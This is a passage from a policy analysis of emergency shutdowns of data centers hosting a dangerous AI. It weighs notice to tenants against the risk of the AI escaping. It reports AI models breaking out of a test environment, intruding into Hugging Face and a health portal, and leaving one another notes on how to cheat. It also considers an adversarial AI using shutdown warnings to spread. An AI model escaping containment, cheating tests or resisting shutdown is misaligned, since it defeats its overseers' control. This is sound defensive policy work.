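Nobody has good figures for A(T). In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort published scenarios by severity and by how difficult they would be to interrupt. They deliberately give no estimates of likelihood, and the scales on their chart are arbitrary. The length of notice matters most in their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, which covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Their milder events are relatively easy to contain, so few would justify closing a shared building, and their most extreme category is permanent by definition.

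In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but note that neither has an agreed measure.

The biggest drawback of giving notice may be the risk that the AI escapes the data center before the shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short phase in which a capable system has escaped its operators' control but still depends on machines that people can identify. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that shutting down an AI that runs only in data centers is relatively straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

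The model can include the risk that the AI escapes during the notice period. Suppose an escape would cause 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening in each hour of notice. That adds about 10 units an hour to the expected harm from waiting, which rules out waiting for failovers but not allowing one hour for an orderly stop. With a 1% chance, the added harm is 100 units an hour, and the authority should close the building immediately. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. If the AI has already escaped, closing the building does much less good, so there is less reason to hurry.

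An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of the timing. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures on July 20. Giving tenants four hours' notice would have added about 1.4% to the 12 days between the models reaching the internet and the first containment measures. Even closing a building without notice on July 19 would have come eight days after the break-in began.

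This is weak evidence about a hostile AI, because the models were trying to solve a test and did limited damage, but it suggests that a slow response can lose more time than giving notice would. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged activity from the same kind of test, but staff decided they didn't need to stop it. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that the models had begun swapping notes on how to cheat.

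Governments can hear about incidents much later still. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health statistics portal on June 18. The prime minister made the intrusion public 14 weeks later and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

Reporting rules also leave room for delay. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare the deadlines in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Even California's 24 hours is six times the four hours that tenants with standby sites need in the table. A government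 worried about speed could shorten these deadlines before denying hospitals an hour to print their patient lists.

### Shutting down at once

The case for giving no notice is that the harm to tenants is limited, while the harm from the AI may not be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Much of the time available for containment may therefore have passed before a minister considers a shutdown. A no-notice rule is also hard to lobby against. The deadlines at 2e2, Nirvanix and UKCloud all moved, and a hospital promised four hours' notice would have good reason to ask for eight.

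But a rule that allows no notice could delay the shutdown, because a minister who expects patients to die will want more evidence before signing the order. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic containment if they know the resulting harm will be manageable. If giving one hour's notice meant the minister decided three hours earlier, the AI would stop two hours sooner.

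The authority may also be able to give some notice without delaying the shutdown. The provider has to confirm that the order is genuine, find the right building and get people to the switches. Operators at the Daejeon data center took three and a half hours to shut down its systems during the fire. If the authority warned tenants when it contacted the provider, the tenants could use that time to prepare. This wouldn't work if the data center already had a switch that cuts the power in seconds, as NC12 might have required. The authority would then have to decide whether to use the switch immediately.

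### Warning critical tenants

If a few hospitals, payment firms and public agencies account for most of the harm from an outage, warning only them gives most of the benefit of a general warning. A limited warning is also less likely to leak, because fewer people receive it, and it keeps the network free for the tenants that need it most. In the stepped example, suppose critical tenants account for 36 of the 40 units saved by four hours' notice. If each hour of delay adds 1 unit of loss, warning only those tenants would bring the total loss to 68, compared with 64 for warning everyone and 100 for warning nobody.

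A provider may not know who its indirect tenants are, so a list of tenants drawn up during the emergency would miss many of them. Even with a complete list, a hospital with no second site could do little more than shut down cleanly and save its most urgent records.

The authority would also have to decide what to do if a critical tenant is not ready when the notice period ends. If it waited for every hospital to leave, the least prepared one would determine how long the AI keeps running. A fixed deadline avoids this but means accepting in advance that some hospitals will miss it. The authority could still help the hospitals furthest behind without moving the deadline, for example by sending staff to carry printed records between wards.

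### Stopping only the AI

Most tenants would prefer that the authority stop the AI and leave everything else running, and officials seem to want this too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran with current and former US officials and policy analysts. Participants played the president's national security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In all four exercises, they wanted to shut down selected physical systems controlled by computers, such as robots and parts of the power and water networks, but doubted that the government could.

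The participants also listed isolating possibly compromised data centers among their "no-regret" options, steps worth taking whoever was behind the attack. But they said they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have on society. Isolating a data center that held several hospitals' records, for example, might quickly do harm that they would regret.

AI developers have already stopped their own systems without shutting down a data center. OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ortutay reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September. In both cases OpenAI still controlled the machines and chose to act. An authority might have to stop a system against the developer's wishes, or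 after the developer had lost control of it.

Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to restricting AI at the level of the data center, for example with switches that turn off its chips. They rate both software controls and controls built into the chips as far from ready. The practical way to shut down only part of a data center today would therefore be a switch for each group of AI machines, on a separate circuit from the servers that tenants rent for ordinary work.

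The authority could instead cut the building's outside connections. Doctors work outside the building, so they would still lose access to their records, as they would in a power cut. But the hospital's systems would keep running with their data intact, and technicians could reconnect them without restarting everything. The authority could also leave a few private lines open for critical tenants if it was confident that the AI could not use them.

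A partial shutdown can also make longer notice worthwhile. Suppose an AI doing 5 units of harm an hour does only 0.5 once technicians have switched off most of its chips. The total loss is then 62 with four hours' notice but 57 with 24 hours' notice, because tenants have time to restore their remote backups. The authority would stay ready to carry out the full shutdown if the harm started to rise again.

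A partial shutdown requires knowing where the AI is. Gruetzemacher warns that responders may not be able to identify the machines an AI depends on, and may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. He also thinks an incident too large for one data center would probably involve many rather than two or three. If he is right, partial shutdown would work best in smaller emergencies. A minister with poor information might close the whole site to be safe, even if a law like NC12 also allowed an order against the AI systems alone.

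### Requiring a second site beforehand

The model supports preparing for a sudden closure. With the smooth curve and an AI doing 1 unit of harm an hour, the best notice is zero once H, the harm from a sudden closure, is 24 units or less. If regulation could cut H by 76%, from 100 units to 24, the authority would no longer face the trade-off and could close the building immediately. The tenants would then lose 24 units, less than half of the 58 that they and the AI's victims would together have lost under the best notice before the cut.

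Gruetzemacher makes a broader version of this argument. He wants governments to make society better able to withstand the shutdown of data centers, networks and power, partly so that leaders will dare to order a shutdown. He also thinks this resilience would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, which would deter an AI that was considering whether to resist human control. The deterrence argument is speculative because, unlike the argument about leaders, it assumes an AI that plans in this way and believes what it reads about government policy.

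Preparation also helps in emergencies that don't involve AI. A second site would have helped the agencies in Daejeon and the companies in Bahrain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. If so, a hospital might use its second site several times, which would make the cost easier to justify.

That cost is the main objection. South Korea is paying about 16 billion won for each live second site, and the Cleveland Clinic needed two years to be able to restore its critical applications in eight hours. Requiring every critical tenant to have a second site would take years, and it would be hardest on the small clinics and councils with the fewest engineers. An emergency could easily come before the work was finished. If the AI was running in several regions, the authority might also have to close the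 second site.

Governments could first require steps that cost much less than a standby site, such as having hospitals copy their most urgent records to a different provider every night.

### Warning the AI, or taking it along

An AI, unlike a fire or windstorm, might react to an evacuation order. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. Warning tenants doesn't change how an accidental failure develops, but an adversarial AI that could read a tenant's email might learn the shutdown deadline and use the remaining time to do more damage or spread.

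In the stepped example, suppose the warning provokes an AI into increasing the harm it does from 1 unit an hour to 10. Four hours' notice then leads to a loss of 100, the same as no notice. One hour's notice is slightly better, with a loss of 90. Giving no notice would be best only if the warning pushed the harm above 20 units an hour. The possibility of a reaction is therefore a strong reason to keep notice short, but a weaker reason to give none.

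If the authority phones named people instead of sending messages through systems the AI might be able to read, the AI is less likely to learn of the shutdown and react. Regular surprise drills would also help. If hospitals often received an hour's notice of a failover without being told why, the AI could infer little from one more instruction. But staff who assume the notice is for a drill may not hurry, and they may skip precautions that matter only in a real shutdown.

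Evacuation also produces large flows of outgoing data just when the authority most wants to stop data from leaving. Inspectors would have trouble checking these flows because hospitals and banks encrypt their data. Giving inspectors the keys would let them read patients' records, which raises a separate legal problem.

This objection is much stronger against full moves than against failovers. A tenant with a standby site has already sent its data out, so it needs to send only the latest changes. A hospital copying 210 GB of urgent records to a destination it registered months ago is also easier to supervise than one sending 500 TB of scans to a provider it signed up with that morning. The authority could allow the small, registered transfers and hold the archives until later.

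Moving a tenant to another data center could also help the AI escape. If the AI has altered a hospital's software, for example, moving that software could give the AI a new place to run. Replication may even have copied the altered software there before anyone issued a warning. The safest remedy is to reinstall the programs from their original supplier and move only the data, but this takes longer than a normal failover and needs people who know how to do it.

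The hospital would also need to know how far back the tampering went, which could be hard to establish. In the OpenAI incident, staff noticed suspicious activity 11 days after the models reached the internet on July 8, and almost ten weeks after agents began leaving one another messages in an internal service on May 12. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data. If a similar AI had access to a hospital's records, restoring a backup from July 7 would lose 11 days of prescriptions, and restoring one from before the first messages would lose almost ten weeks of them.

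Few hospitals could work from records that old. It would be more practical to run the old backup as the main system and keep the newer records as a read-only reference. Doctors would check the newer records with the patient before relying on them. The new site could also run the hospital's systems without outside connections for the first few hours, while technicians looked for anything unusual. Each precaution lengthens the evacuation, so an authority that demanded them all could not expect tenants to finish in four hours.

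### False alarms

The calculations so far assume that the AI is dangerous. If a dangerous AI does 5 units of harm an hour but only one alarm in five is genuine, the average harm across all alarms is 1 unit an hour. In the smooth model, using this average raises the best notice from zero to 34 hours. The closure harms tenants whether or not the alarm is genuine, so doubt about the alarm is a reason to give more notice.

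Waiting also gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm is genuine. Suppose this takes them four hours, while tenants with standby sites fail over. If the alarm is false, the authority cancels the shutdown. If it is genuine, the loss is 80 units, as in the table. With a one-in-five chance that the alarm is genuine, the expected loss is 16 units, ignoring losses from needless failovers.

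Alternatively, the authority could close the building first and reopen it after four hours if the alarm proves false. If that short closure does 10 units of harm, the expected loss is one-fifth of 100 plus four-fifths of 10, or 28. With these numbers, closing first is better only if the AI would do more than 20 units of harm an hour when the alarm is real. The case for closing first would be stronger if investigators could work only after the AI had stopped, or if its harm was growing quickly. A difficult restart would weaken that case. In Daejeon, technicians needed most of two days before they could begin restoring systems, though the fire was partly to blame.

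There is little official guidance on when to raise the alarm, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues worry that without a usable definition, officials will end up "crying wolf" over lesser events and make people sceptical of real ones. A tenant that had switched to its backup systems twice for false alarms might well ignore the third warning. The decision on June 27 to let OpenAI's test continue was the opposite error, as the company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Lowering the threshold for an emergency response would make such delays less likely but false alarms more likely.

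The authority should need much stronger evidence to order a power cutoff than to tell tenants to prepare. Preparing means some overtime and the risk of a botched failover, so fairly weak evidence could justify it. Gruetzemacher similarly advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because of the harm a false positive would do. Reimbursing tenants for responding to false alarms would help keep them responsive, and each false alarm would at least test their plans.

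### Getting the data back afterwards

Tenants with everything in one building have the most to lose and can do the least with a few hours' notice. Access to their data after the shutdown may help them more. In the stepped example, they account for the 45 units of harm that remain even after 24 hours' notice. If supervised access within a few days cut that to 20, the total loss with four hours' notice and an AI doing 1 unit of harm an hour would fall from 64 to 39. Extending the notice would not bring the total nearly that low, and supervised access gives the AI no extra time.

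Access would have to wait until investigators had dealt with the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment too early puts everyone back where they started, because an AI may have left dormant copies of itself. OpenAI's experience in July is a mild example. On July 5, it took offline an internal service that its agents had broken into, and it preserved the service's storage. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its tests on July 7. The next day, agents began getting out through another flaw in the same service.

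The authority could return data long before it let any programs run again. Technicians could connect one tenant's disks at a time to a machine with no outside connections, copy the records in a plain format and leave the software behind. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" in which data centers could restart for diagnosis after an incident, and that mode could include a way to read tenants' files. Hospitals would go first, starting with the records of current patients.

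Tenants would need to know before the emergency that they could rely on their data being preserved. Kyle Goodwin's files were still on Megaupload's servers years after the seizure because nobody had settled who should pay to retrieve them. A law that allowed shutdowns could require the authority to preserve the disks unless destroying them was the only way to stop the AI. It could also set a date for supervised access and specify who pays. A hospital that trusted such a promise could spend its one hour of notice on its patients instead of trying to copy ten years of scans.
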